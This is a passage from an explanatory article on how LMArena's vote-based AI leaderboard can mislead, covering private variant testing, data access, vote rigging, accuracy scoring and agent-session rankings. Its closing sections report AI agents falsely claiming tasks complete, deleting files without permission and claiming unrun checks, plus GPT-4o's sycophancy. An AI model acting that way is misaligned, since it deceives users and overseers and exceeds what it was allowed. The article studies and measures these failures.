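| 2 | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| 10 | 16 | 10 | 4 |
| 27 | 20 | 13 | 5 |
| 50 | 23 | 14 | 6 |

Each additional copy tested adds less to the error. Testing fifty copies produces an error less than 50% larger than testing ten, whereas collecting four times as many votes for each copy would halve the error.

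New votes also shrink the error, because the winning copy's early luck doesn't carry over to them. If the best of fifty copies starts out 14 points too high on 3,000 votes, 3,000 new votes bring the error down to about 7 points, and 27,000 new votes in total bring it down to 1.4. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the error at once, but the score would then have a wide confidence interval until enough new votes came in.

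### Luck and choice

Companies rarely have a reason to test identical copies. Late in development they usually have several candidates, trained with slightly different data or settings, and each does better on some tasks than on others. The highest-scoring candidate may have been lucky, but voters may also really prefer it.

Singh and colleagues imagined fifty variants with 3,000 votes each, whose true scores had a standard deviation of 20 points. They estimated that the highest measured score would be about 56 points above the average true score, but an exact calculation gives 47. Their formula multiplies the spread of the scores by √(2 ln N), where N is the number of variants, and this is accurate only when N is enormous. For ten variants, the formula's multiplier is 2.15, while the correct one is 1.54.

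The measured scores vary for two reasons, and their variances add up:

20² (true differences) + 6.3² (chance) ≈ 440

True differences make up 400 of the 440, or 91%. On average, about 43 of the winner's 47 points are therefore real and would remain after any number of new votes. About 4 points are luck, compared with 14 for fifty identical copies, because true differences now mostly determine which model wins.

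Most of the gain is real, since voters do prefer the chosen variant to the average one by that much. Singh and colleagues treat all of it as bias and warn that collecting more votes won't eliminate it. LMArena's team distinguished the real gain from bias in *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note on the simulation, and argued that helping to select the best model is part of a benchmark's job.

LMArena is right if the score records its voters' preferences, but the chosen variant may not be better at anything else. A company that picks by votes may release a cheerful variant and drop a drier one that makes fewer mistakes.

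Singh and colleagues also simulated a contest between two companies. The first had slightly weaker models on average but could test several and publish the best, while the second could submit only one. The first company ranked higher. If its published model was better than the second company's, the ranking is correct about those two models, but it is misleading about which company generally builds better ones. The second company may also have had a stronger variant that it never got to test.

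### The private variants of early 2025

To estimate how much private testing was happening, Singh and colleagues ran a script that took part in about 5,800 battles between January and March 2025 and asked the models who they were. They attributed 27 private variants in the main chat battles to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and another 16 in image battles to Meta. They found none from academic laboratories.

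Asking a model who made it is an unreliable way to identify its maker. LMArena's own experimental routers answered that they were ChatGPT or a Google model, and Singh and colleagues had to reassign them based on their names. A few of the 27 models could also be misattributed, but LMArena does not dispute the count in its reply, *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*.

If all 27 variants had been identical and had received 3,000 votes each, picking the one with the highest score would have added about 13 points through luck. That is probably far too little to explain why the downloadable Llama 4 Maverick ranked so far below the version Meta had advertised.

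Singh and colleagues also point to how quickly the top-ranked model changed. An experimental Gemini model reached first place on 14 November 2024, a new ChatGPT-4o replaced it on 20 November, and another experimental Gemini model took first place a day later. A week is too short to develop a new model, so Google probably had several versions in testing. We can't tell from this how many others it tested and dropped.

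The most direct evidence comes from a March 2025 experiment. Singh and colleagues, mostly from Cohere, entered two copies of the company's Aya-Vision-8B without telling LMArena they were identical. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, each with a margin of roughly ±21, and four other models ranked between them.

LMArena correctly replied that the intervals overlap, so the gap is ordinary noise. The margin on the difference is about ±30 points, and two identical models would end up at least 17 points apart about a quarter of the time. But a company can exploit that noise by publishing only the higher score. The experiment shows that an identical copy can land several places higher by chance, but it gives no reason to think that Arena measures models badly.

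They also entered two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between. The 38-point gap has a margin of error of about ±34, so voters probably preferred the higher-scoring version, though perhaps only slightly.

### How much does private testing add?

LMArena objected most strongly to the claim that private testing could add 100 points or more. The preprint by Singh and colleagues gives inconsistent figures for this gain. It is about 100 points for ten variants in a summary box, but about 50 points for twenty variants in the main text and an appendix.

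The larger figure is probably left over from an earlier simulation. In its note, LMArena criticises a plot of scores drawn at random from a bell curve, without the Bradley–Terry model. The simulation in the revised preprint instead generates battles and fits Bradley–Terry scores to them. Singh and colleagues presented a version of the paper at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, but its abstract gives no figure for the gain, and neither do the conference slides by Singh, Nan and colleagues. The 100-point claim therefore has little support.

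Even the 50-point estimate depends on how much the variants' true scores differ, which the researchers had to assume. LMArena also made this criticism, and it is fair. If the true scores varied half as much, the gain would be nearly half as large.

LMArena simulated tests of identical variants, starting from real Arena data, and found a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each. For the same case, Singh and colleagues' formula gives 17.7 points and the exact calculation gives 14. Ties make scores vary less, which may explain part of the difference between 14 and 11. LMArena's estimate of the gain from luck alone is therefore more accurate than its critics', but it leaves out whatever a company gains by choosing among variants that differ. A gain of 11 points is also not always negligible, since second and third place were 11 points apart in mid-November 2026.

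The two sides also disagree about whether the testing was secret. Singh and colleagues call it an "unstated policy" and say they learned of it only in November 2024, when they asked LMArena why Cohere's models were getting so few battles. LMArena responds that it has published its rules for unreleased models since March 2024. Willison, an independent developer, recalled that the site's users knew about anonymous previews and enjoyed them, but he was surprised by the scale of the testing.

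So it was public knowledge that private tests existed, but apparently not that companies could run many at once. In the same reply, LMArena promised that a future policy would "explicitly state" that companies may test multiple variants, which suggests that the existing policy didn't make this clear.

LMArena also denied favouring large laboratories. It said that any company could submit as many variants as the system had room for, and that it had helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. Singh and colleagues respond that Cohere had tested no private variants before their experiment. An equal right to test is of little use to a laboratory that doesn't know about it. Academic laboratories may be absent for that reason, or because they had fewer models to test.

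### Who gets the battles

Some models also appeared in far more battles than others. On 28 February 2025, OpenAI's new GPT-4.5 preview was in 34 of the 100 battles the script collected. On 31 January, a private Google variant called "enigma" was in 52 of 152 (34%). The highest daily share for any model from the small company Reka or the non-profit Allen Institute for AI was just over 3%.

These figures come from each company's best day, so companies with many models had more chances of an unusually high figure. But chance alone can't explain a tenfold difference. LMArena attributes it to showing the best models more often, whoever made them, because users enjoy the site more that way.

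Extra battles narrow a model's margin of error and give its maker more data, but they don't raise its expected score. A company that runs its own model can see every prompt Arena sends to it. According to Singh and colleagues, a developer whose model ran on somebody else's computers had to rely on public releases or ask for 20% of the data from its model's battles. Private variants bring in more prompts. Cohere's share of prompts rose from 5.9% with one variant to 19.4% with three.

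The revised preprint estimates how all the battle data were divided:

| Recipient | Share of the data |
|---|---|
| All proprietary models | 61.4% |
| of which OpenAI | 20.4% |
| of which Google | 19.2% |
| 83 open-weight models | 29.7% |
| 41 fully open-source models | 8.9% |

Anyone can download an open-weight model, though its licence may restrict how people use it. LMArena complained that its critics had put open models at only 8.8% of the data, when the true figure was 40.9%. The lower figure covers only models with the most permissive licences and leaves out Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Adding the two open groups in the table gives 38.6%, close to LMArena's figure.

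Proprietary models received about 60% of the data, though they made up slightly less than half of the 243 public models in the study. On average, each one got about 1.7 times as much data as an open model. Singh and colleagues are right that the division was unequal, but it is harder to tell whether it was unfair, because a site that shows popular models more often will produce the same pattern without favouring any company.

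### Training towards the votes

Data from past battles can help a company predict future ones. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 single-message conversations that Arena had sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. On average, about 20% of a month's prompts were repeats or near-repeats. Of the prompts from December, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, and 9% appeared again in identical or very similar form.

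Suppose 9% of this month's prompts were repeated from last month, and a company raised its model's win rate on those from 50% to 80% by preparing excellent answers. The model's overall win rate would rise from 50% to 52.7%, which is worth about 19 rating points. The real benefit should be smaller, because Arena limits how many battles on its most common prompts count towards the ranking, and Singh and colleagues measured the prompts before Arena applied that limit.

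A company could gain more by learning what kinds of things Arena's users ask. The site limited prompts to 12,000 characters, which ruled out long documents such as some contracts. Singh and colleagues cite an outside analysis of 33,000 released conversations that found dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. A company can use such patterns without training on the battles themselves, either by giving more weight to similar material it already has or by generating new examples that resemble Arena's prompts.

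To measure the possible benefit, Singh and colleagues trained three versions of a Cohere model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Training was equally long for each, but 0%, 30% or 70% of the examples came from Arena battles. The rest came from Cohere's own collection, which covered following instructions, other languages, mathematics and code.

They tested the versions on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts from Arena users. GPT-4o judged each answer against one from Llama 3.1 8B. They also used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects.

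| Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, which is the "112%" gain in the abstract. On Arena's scale, that change against the same opponent would equal about 200 points. The MMLU scores did not improve, and Singh and colleagues conclude that the benefit was specific to Arena.

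LMArena objected that the experiment involved no human votes. Arena-Hard has a fixed set of prompts and an AI judge, so a gain there may not appear on Arena. Singh and colleagues point out that Arena-Hard's rankings have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's. But a test can rank ordinary models correctly and still overrate one whose training resembles the test. Singh and colleagues give the same warning about Arena itself, quoting Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target.

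The experiment has another weakness that LMArena didn't mention. The Arena examples may have been better training data for answering difficult, open-ended requests. If so, the model improved in ways that people who have never visited Arena would notice. The flat MMLU scores don't rule this out, because a model can learn to explain things more clearly without answering more exam questions correctly.

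Researchers could settle this question by collecting human votes on all three versions, both on Arena and from recruited participants who bring their own tasks. If the version trained on the most Arena data won more often only on Arena, its training would have fitted it to the site. If it won more often with both groups, most of the gain would be a real improvement in its answers. The published experiment shows that Arena data can greatly raise a score on a closely related test, which gives companies a good reason to want the data. It didn't measure how many points any company has gained on Arena this way.

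### Rigged votes

A company's supporters could also raise its models' scores by voting dishonestly. Singh and colleagues did not investigate this, but they cite three studies that did. Huang and colleagues (2025) found that attackers needed few resources to work out which model had written an answer, and could then vote for or against it. Zhao and colleagues (2024) and Min and colleagues (2025) found that several voting strategies could raise a model's ranking.

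By a rough estimate from the Bradley–Terry model, about 90 false wins would raise a model's score by 10 points if it had 3,000 honest votes and won half its battles against equally strong opponents. If it had 27,000 honest votes, the same rise would take about 800 false wins.

Because Arena chooses the pairs, an attacker has to wait for the target model to appear. If it appears in 4% of battles, collecting 90 false wins takes about 2,200 battles. The script that Singh and colleagues used often completed about 150 battles in a day, so a similar one would need roughly two weeks. Their script showed that a bot could take part in thousands of battles despite the site's protection against bots. It did not distort the ranking, because it asked the models to identify themselves and Arena discards such battles, but an attacker who recognised the model by its style would not need to ask.

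A company's own staff could more easily recognise its model. If the company runs the model itself, it can check whether a prompt an employee typed into Arena reached its servers. Singh and colleagues also worry that Arena tells companies when their tests begin and which code names their models have. They report no case of a company rigging votes.

Arena limits votes from one internet address, which makes an attack more expensive because the attacker needs many addresses. The 2024 test for anomalous voters can catch someone who keeps voting for a weak model against much stronger ones, but it would probably miss someone who promotes a model in close contests. When half of all earlier voters chose the same model, a vote for it has a p of about 0.5 and adds 1.4 to the user's total. Ten such votes add 14, far below the threshold of about 35.

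The newer filter, whose details Arena hasn't published, may do better. A large number of honest votes also protects a score, even if no one identifies the attacker, because the number of false votes needed to shift the score grows in proportion to the number of honest ones. New models have the least protection because they have the fewest votes, and their launch publicity also benefits most from a high rank.

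### The rules now

Arena's current policy openly allows companies to test as many variants of an unreleased model as its system can handle. Arena collects at least 1,000 votes on each variant, and typically more, unless the company withdraws it first. Arena shares the results privately with the company. If the company releases the model, its score is preliminary at first.

Companies can hide poor results for private variants they test on Arena. Once Arena begins testing a publicly released model, however, it completes the test and publishes the score, so the company can't hide a poor result.

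Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to go further by publishing every variant's score permanently and limiting each company to, for example, three variants at a time. Arena has adopted neither proposal. With three identical variants and 3,000 votes each, the expected error from luck would be about 5 points. If a company tested ten such variants under the current rules, with the minimum of 1,000 votes each, the expected error would be about 17 points.

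Readers can tell from the preliminary label that a score may have this error, but Arena doesn't say whether votes from before the release still count after the label comes off. If Arena also published the number of variants behind each score, readers could work out how much to allow for luck.

Arena also shares the conversations from these private tests with the companies "to help them improve their models". The policy deliberately gives them the kind of data that Singh and colleagues worried about. It may lead to better models, but the companies that run the most tests learn the most about Arena's users.

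### Selling evaluations to the companies in the ranking

Since September 2025 Arena has also sold such information through AI Evaluations, a service that gives AI laboratories and other businesses detailed analyses of how models perform with Arena's users. The company's annualised revenue (recent income projected over a full year) was $30 million around the start of 2026 and reached $100 million in June. Constantin reported that this income depends on how much customers use the service and is not recurring, so a dissatisfied laboratory could presumably cut its spending quickly.

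Arena has also raised money from investors. IT之家 reported rounds of $150 million in January 2026 and $200 million in October, the second led by the venture capital firms Lightspeed and Khosla Ventures. In March, TechCrunch (2026) introduced an interview with two of Arena's founders by asking how they could build a neutral benchmark when "the companies they're ranking are also their backers".

When it announced the October funding, Arena justified its service by arguing that fixed tests stop working once models recognise them, and that the world needs a neutral third party to check how AI behaves in real use. Arena also has a commercial reason to protect the ranking. *Perception of Bias From Paid Campaigns*, an investment-research page by Sacra, says the business works only if buyers believe nobody can buy a place on the public leaderboard. Sacra counts more than 300 pre-release tests and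 more than 400 public models in the ranking, and sees the appearance of a conflict of interest even if the scoring is sound.

Neither Sacra nor Singh and colleagues report a case in which a payment changed a score, though Singh and colleagues finished collecting data before the paid service began. A customer could still benefit without favourable treatment. If a laboratory pays for an analysis and learns that voters dislike its model's long answers to simple questions, it can shorten them before the next release and win more votes fairly. A rival that can't afford the analysis would have to find the problem by itself.

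## Do the models that win votes also do better by other measures?

A voter may prefer an answer because it is right, or because it sounds confident and reads well even though it is wrong. The vote is the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires checking the models' answers in some other way.

### Experts judging the same battles

In 2024 Chiang and colleagues asked graduate students at Berkeley to re-judge 160 battles in which GPT-4-Turbo was compared with Llama-2-13b or GPT-3.5-Turbo, both much weaker models. The students didn't know which model had written which answer, and they looked up facts with a search engine. They agreed with the original voters 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed most of that difference to voters who made mistakes or missed factual errors. The students disagreed with each other mostly on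 prompts with no single right answer.

These figures say less about individual votes than they seem to. On average, voters chose GPT-4-Turbo about 79% of the time and the students chose it about 87% of the time. Two people who picked it that often without reading anything would still agree on 71% of battles:

0.79 × 0.87 + 0.21 × 0.13 = 0.71

Overall, voters and students both put the same model first, but the students gave it a bigger lead. Voters' mistakes had therefore made a real gap look smaller, as random errors usually do.

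Today's leading models are much closer, and small differences in the kind of mistake voters make could decide which one ranks first. Suppose careful experts would prefer model A to model B in 52% of battles. If voters get 20% of battles wrong, regardless of which model should win, A still wins 51.2%. But suppose B's errors are harder to spot, so voters wrongly choose B in 22% of the battles A should win and wrongly choose A in only 18% of the battles B should win. A then wins 49.2%, and B ranks higher. With the same error rates, a model that should win 88% of its battles would still win 71%.

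A newer re-judging agreed with voters much less often. Surge AI, the data company that criticised Arena over Llama 4, reviewed 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them, 39% strongly. If voters had chosen at random, Surge would have disagreed with about half of their decisive votes. Real votes very likely carry some information, since newer models could not otherwise have overtaken older ones so consistently. Closer battles and the way Surge picked and judged the votes may each explain part of the contrast with 2024. Surge also sells human evaluations to AI companies, which gives it a reason to find fault with free ones.

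### Adding accuracy to the score

In July 2026, Arena began offering a version of its text and search rankings that takes accuracy into account. It uses AI to check facts because graduate students can't check a hundred thousand battles. Arena draws battles at random, splits each answer into single claims, and keeps those that someone could verify on the web. For example, it keeps a statement about the default setting of a function in PyTorch, a programming library, but not "The current president is doing a good job." AI agents then search for evidence and give each claim a probability of being true. Arena adjusts these probabilities using a set of claims it already knows to be true or false.

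The answer with the higher average probability wins the battle on accuracy, and a bigger difference counts as a stronger win:

accuracy result for A = 1 / (1 + e^(−(t_A − t_B)/T))

Here t is the average probability for an answer's claims. Arena chose the constant T so that the accuracy results vary about as much as the votes do. If only one answer makes checkable claims, that answer ties when they are mostly true and loses when they are mostly false, so a model never loses on accuracy by making no checkable claims.

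The fit then looks for one set of strengths that suits both the votes and the accuracy results. Apart from a small penalty on extreme values, it minimises

(1 − w) × (misfit to votes) + w × (misfit to accuracy results)

where w is 25% by default. Suppose A wins 55% of the votes against B but only 40% on accuracy. With just these two models, and each kind of result averaged over its own battles, A's combined win rate is 0.75 × 55% + 0.25 × 40% = 51.25%. Its lead shrinks from 35 points to 9, and B would overtake it if w rose above a third. Arena expects that at the default weight inaccurate models "will be essentially unable to top the leaderboard". In this example the less accurate model stays ahead, so whether Arena is right depends on how large the lead in votes is.

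Arena labelled more than two million claims, including 1.3 million from about 130,000 text battles. In the text battles, 87% of claims were true, and the average answer made five claims. If errors fell at random, about half of all five-claim answers would contain at least one. The real share is probably lower because errors tend to cluster in difficult answers, but errors are still common in the text people vote on. Claims about mathematics were true most often, and claims in legal and government tasks least often.

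Most of the top models by votes lost points as the weight on accuracy rose. OpenAI's GPT models and the Grok models gained or stayed level, while Claude and Gemini models fell or stayed level. Meta's muse-spark-1.1 and Baidu's ernie-5.1 lost many points. Grok 4.1 had narrowly led Claude Opus 4.5 in votes on general prompts in December 2025, but its series was much less accurate than the earlier Grok-4-0709.

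Nearly every company's vote scores have risen over time, but only OpenAI's flagship models have also become steadily more accurate. In July 2026, the Gemini 2.5 models were still Google's most accurate, although voters preferred several newer Google models.

Across models, Arena found only a weak positive relationship between accuracy and votes. The relationship would be fairly weak even if voters noticed errors, so it isn't good evidence that they don't. Suppose one model gets 90% of its claims right and another gets 84%. With five claims per answer, they make 0.5 and 0.8 false claims on average, so in many battles a voter who checked every claim would find no difference in accuracy and would have to decide on other grounds. A more direct test would count how often voters chose the less accurate answer in battles where the difference was plain.

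The accuracy measure has faults of its own. It averages over claims, so an answer with two false statements among twenty scores better than one with a single false statement among three. The AI checkers can also be wrong, particularly about subjects with little written about them. Still, the measure tests for errors directly, whereas style control adjusts only for features that might distract voters from them. Readers have to switch the accuracy measure on, according to Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026), so the scores that people usually quote don't include it.

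### The GPT-4o update that users liked

People can also like an answer that is bad for them. In late April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days because the model had become *sycophantic*, meaning it told users what they wanted to hear. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Among other changes, it had trained the model partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI thinks the changes together weakened the training signal that had limited flattery. Before the release, it ran an A/B test, giving some users the update while others kept the old version, and those who tried the update seemed to like it. A few expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but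 OpenAI had no release check for sycophancy and released the update based on the favourable numbers.

OpenAI assigned users to versions at random in that test, so they probably did prefer the update, at least while the test lasted. OpenAI's mistake was to infer that the update was better because users preferred it. Testing more users would only have made OpenAI more confident in that wrong conclusion.

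Arena voters see two answers side by side, which might make flattery easier to spot than in a product that shows only one. But most Arena votes come after a message or two. Someone who asks whether to quit a job can vote for the more encouraging answer immediately, but will learn only months later whether it was good advice.

### Votes and benchmarks

Flattery doesn't affect benchmark scores when the tasks have answers that someone can mark. In January 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis published a new version of its Intelligence Index, which averages ten benchmarks of economically useful work, recall of facts without guessing, and reasoning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51, followed by Claude Opus 4.5 with 49 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview with 48.

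Voters produced a different order that month. On 16 January a Google model led Arena's text ranking with 1490 ±5. Anthropic's best model was fourth with 1470, and OpenAI's best was ninth with 1458 ±5. A 32-point lead means voters would choose Google's model over OpenAI's about 55% of the time. The margin on that lead is only about ±7 points, so chance can't explain why OpenAI, which led the benchmarks, trailed Google in the votes.

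The two results are compatible. GPT-5.2 scored its 51 at an extra-high reasoning setting, which people chatting casually may not want to wait for, and few Arena prompts resemble a hard reasoning test. The index also depends on its mix of tasks. Artificial Analysis had just replaced three tests that the best models had largely mastered, and with models only one or two points apart, a different choice of tests could have changed the order. Both lists had models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI near the top but ordered closely matched models differently. Votes between such models also depend most on the prompts and the voters.

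### AI judges trained on votes

Benchmarks need tasks that someone can grade, and votes take days to collect. An AI judge can compare answers to any prompt within minutes. In July 2026, Arena began using one to give new models a provisional score, called AutoEval, on the day they come out.

The judge is a *reward model*, which takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number. Arena trained it on millions of votes so that winning answers get higher numbers than losing ones. To score a new model, Arena takes prompts and answers from past battles and has the new model answer the same prompts. The reward model rates both answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula converts the difference between their numbers into the chance that a voter would prefer the new answer. Arena combines these estimated votes with people's votes on the other models and runs its usual fit. It gets a ranking in under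 an hour, labels the new model's score as an AutoEval, and updates the score when enough people have voted.

Arena tested AutoEval on models released after April 2026, using a judge trained only on earlier votes. The test is fair because the judge had never seen these models. AutoEval's ranking had a correlation above 0.98 with the ranking from real votes, but a high correlation is easier to reach when many of the models are far apart. In comparisons among more than 40 models, AutoEval picked the right winner over 90% of the time when the true gap was above 10 points, and every time when it was above 15. The top two models on 22 November were 7 points apart, and at that distance AutoEval is little help in deciding which is better.

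AutoEval's agreement with the votes shows that voters' preferences are predictable, but not that voters are right. Arena built the judge to imitate voters, so if voters tend to miss a certain kind of false claim, the judge will learn to miss it too.

Reward models can also be biased. Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2025) found in *CHARM* that reward models systematically score certain models' answers too high. They correct the reward model using those models' Arena scores. This correction needs an Arena score, which a new model doesn't have yet. Arena wants an AutoEval for new models because they lack that score.

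A chat model can also act as the judge without being trained on votes. Arena found its reward model 8–10% more accurate at predicting people's preferences than GPT-5 and two Gemini 3 models. In September 2026 Arena reported that chat models also choose their own answers 70% more often than people do, which is a drawback when they compare answers from competing companies. For example, if people picked a model's answer in 40% of its battles, the model itself would pick it in 68%.

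Some of that preference may be justified, because a strong model may recognise a good solution that a hurried voter doesn't understand. Researchers can test this by using questions with known answers and counting how often a judge picks its own wrong answer over a rival's right one. When comparing two companies' models, neither model should be the judge.

In November 2026 Arena described another approach, in which AI judges test an application by clicking through it as a user would. Arena trained a model using only these judges' verdicts, and the model gained 50 Arena points. This suggests that, at least for applications, a model that learns to make things work also tends to win more votes.

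### Scores from working sessions

Since June 2026, Arena has also ranked models by what happens while people use them. In its Agent Mode, users give a whole job, such as building a website or analysing a spreadsheet, to a model that can search the web, write files and run commands. They work with one model at a time, sometimes over hundreds of messages, and don't vote between two answers. In one week the site handled 160,480 such tasks. Writing code was the largest category, at 17.5%, followed by research and lookup at 10.8%.

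The site chooses the model for each session at random and doesn't tell the user which one it is. Arena (2026) treats this as a randomised trial, in which each model is a treatment and the session supplies the outcome. The effect of model a is

effect(a) = (average outcome with a) − (average outcome across all models)

The second average weights every model equally, however many sessions it had. Within each model's own average, a session gets more weight if the site was unlikely to draw that model and less if the session is old. Giving old sessions less weight reduces a problem with the vote ranking, where battles with models that left the site long ago still affect the scores.

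Suppose three models complete 60%, 50% and 40% of their tasks. The average is 50%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 percentage points. If a fourth model joins and completes 70%, the average rises to 55% and the first three models' effects drop to +5, −5 and −15, although none of those models has changed. The differences between them stay the same, so comparing models on the same date is more reliable than following one model's number over time.

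In a battle, two models answer the same prompt, but here one model may get an easy request from one user while another gets a hard request from someone else. Random assignment evens out these differences only over many sessions. In mid-August, Arena (2026) had 1,793,983 sessions for 49 models, or about 37,000 per model on average. If every session produced a clear success or failure, the margin of error on one model's success rate would be about half a percentage point.

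At launch Arena averaged five outcomes, which it calls signals:

- whether the user finally marked the task as a success
- whether the user praised the work more than they complained about it
- whether the model successfully fixed something after the user corrected it
- how quickly it recovered from an error in bash, the language of the command line
- whether it tried to use a tool that didn't exist

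The current version, described by Arena (2026), gives equal weight to four signals and leaves out the one for nonexistent tools.

### Two signals that rewarded mistakes

Arena had to redefine two of the signals in the autumn, because random assignment makes a comparison fair only if all the sessions are included. The signal for corrections, called Steerability, originally counted only the moments after a user had corrected the model. Suppose users correct model X in 10 of 100 tasks and it fixes 6 of the problems, while they correct model Y in 40 of 100 tasks and it fixes 30. Y scores higher, at 75% to X's 60%, even though it leaves 10 users with an unsolved problem and X leaves only 4.

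X gets no credit for the 30 extra tasks it did without a correction. Its few remaining mistakes may also be the hardest to fix, in which case the two percentages describe different kinds of problems. On 30 September, Arena extended the signal to every model turn it can judge, so getting something right the first time now counts. Repeated corrections still count more heavily than a single one that the model resolves at once. Arena noted that the newest models need fewer corrections, an advantage the old score didn't reflect.

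Bash Recovery had the same flaw. It measured how many turns a model took to run a working command after an error, so a model that never made an error got no credit. Any successful command after the error counted as a recovery, even one unrelated to the original problem. On 12 October Arena replaced it with Bash Reliability, which measures failures per command.

At the same time, Arena changed how it detects failures. Its old rules sometimes counted correct tests and empty search results as errors, and missed real errors inside a chain of commands. A language model now decides whether a command failed and whether the agent was at fault. Many models changed rank as a result, though none had become better or worse at using the command line. Comparing agent rankings from September and November therefore requires scores calculated the same way for both dates.

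Other signals may still leave some sessions out. A user who gives up in frustration may close the window without marking the task a failure. If Arena counts only marked tasks, it could miss some failures of the model that frustrated users most. Arena also sometimes switches to another model mid-session when a response is likely to break the session. It would be fairest to count that session against the model that started it, since otherwise a model that often breaks down would benefit from the switches.

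### The same models under both methods

Arena published both vote rankings and agent rankings on 22 November 2026, so the two can be compared directly. This table combines Arena's votes on chat prompts with its *Coding Index* (2026), which covers coding sessions in Agent Mode.

| Model | Votes, all prompts | Votes, software and IT | Agent coding | Median cost of a coding task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
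| Gemini 4 Carbon (High) | 1st | 1st | 7th | $2.17 |
| Gemini 4 Argon (High) | 2nd | 2nd | below 15th | – |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (High) | 5th | 9th | 5th | $4.71 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) | 8th | below 15th | 1st | $33.11 |

Claude Fable 5.2 leads the coding sessions by a wide margin but doesn't reach the top fifteen in votes on software prompts. The versions and settings have the same names in both rankings, so a different snapshot probably doesn't explain the gap. But the work is very different. A chat prompt about software may ask for an explanation or a short function, and the voter reads two answers and picks one. In a coding session, the model writes files, runs them and responds to complaints, and Fable 5.2 typically takes an hour per task. Its strengths may only matter on long jobs. Voters may also miss advantages that become obvious when someone tries to use the code.

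The signals help a little in choosing between these explanations. If Fable 5.2 led mainly because its programs worked better, it should be well ahead in how often users mark a task as done. On that signal it was second with 1,338, just behind the cheaper Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) with 1,346. Its 107-point lead on the whole index must therefore come from the other signals: more praise, fewer or better-handled corrections, or fewer failed commands. (These numbers look like Arena scores, but Arena doesn't calculate them from battles, so they don't translate into win rates.)

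OpenAI's models did better on the January benchmarks and on accuracy than in votes. By November, Claude models held the first three places for agent coding while Gemini led the votes, so votes don't always underrate OpenAI or overrate Anthropic.

### Failures that users may not see

The agent ranking still depends partly on people's opinions. Two of its four signals, task completion and praise, record whether the user was satisfied. A model could raise both by flattering people, as the withdrawn GPT-4o did, or by claiming to have finished when it hadn't. A user who believes the claim will press the approve button. Arena found that agents do sometimes present incomplete work as complete, which it calls "bluffing".

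In October 2026 Arena introduced a separate Alignment Index to count such failures. It covers three kinds:

- *unauthorised action*, when a model goes beyond what the user asked for or permitted
- *false attribution*, when it credits the user with something that the evidence contradicts
- *deceptive completion*, when it says that a task is complete and it isn't

The first edition compared 27 models across 90,000 sessions. GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 were among the best, and newer generations generally did better than older ones. Even the leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have run checks they hadn't run. With about 3,300 sessions per model, a 2% failure rate has a margin of error of about half a percentage point, so the index can distinguish good models from bad ones but not two good models with similar records.

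A chat vote would rarely pick up any of this, because the models in an ordinary battle have no files to delete. On harmful requests, votes may even favor the model that helps. On 3 December Arena published a test of 15 open-weight models, using 735 real users' requests for help with cyberattacks, fraud or invasions of privacy. Each model got every request five times in a sandbox cut off from the internet, and AI judges decided whether it had helped. On average the models helped in about 15% of runs, ranging from 3.6% for Inkling 2 Small to 44.2% for MiniMax M3.1 Flash. Refusing was the trait that lost models the most votes in the study by Movva and colleagues, so a model that scored well on this test might well have lost a battle on the same prompts.
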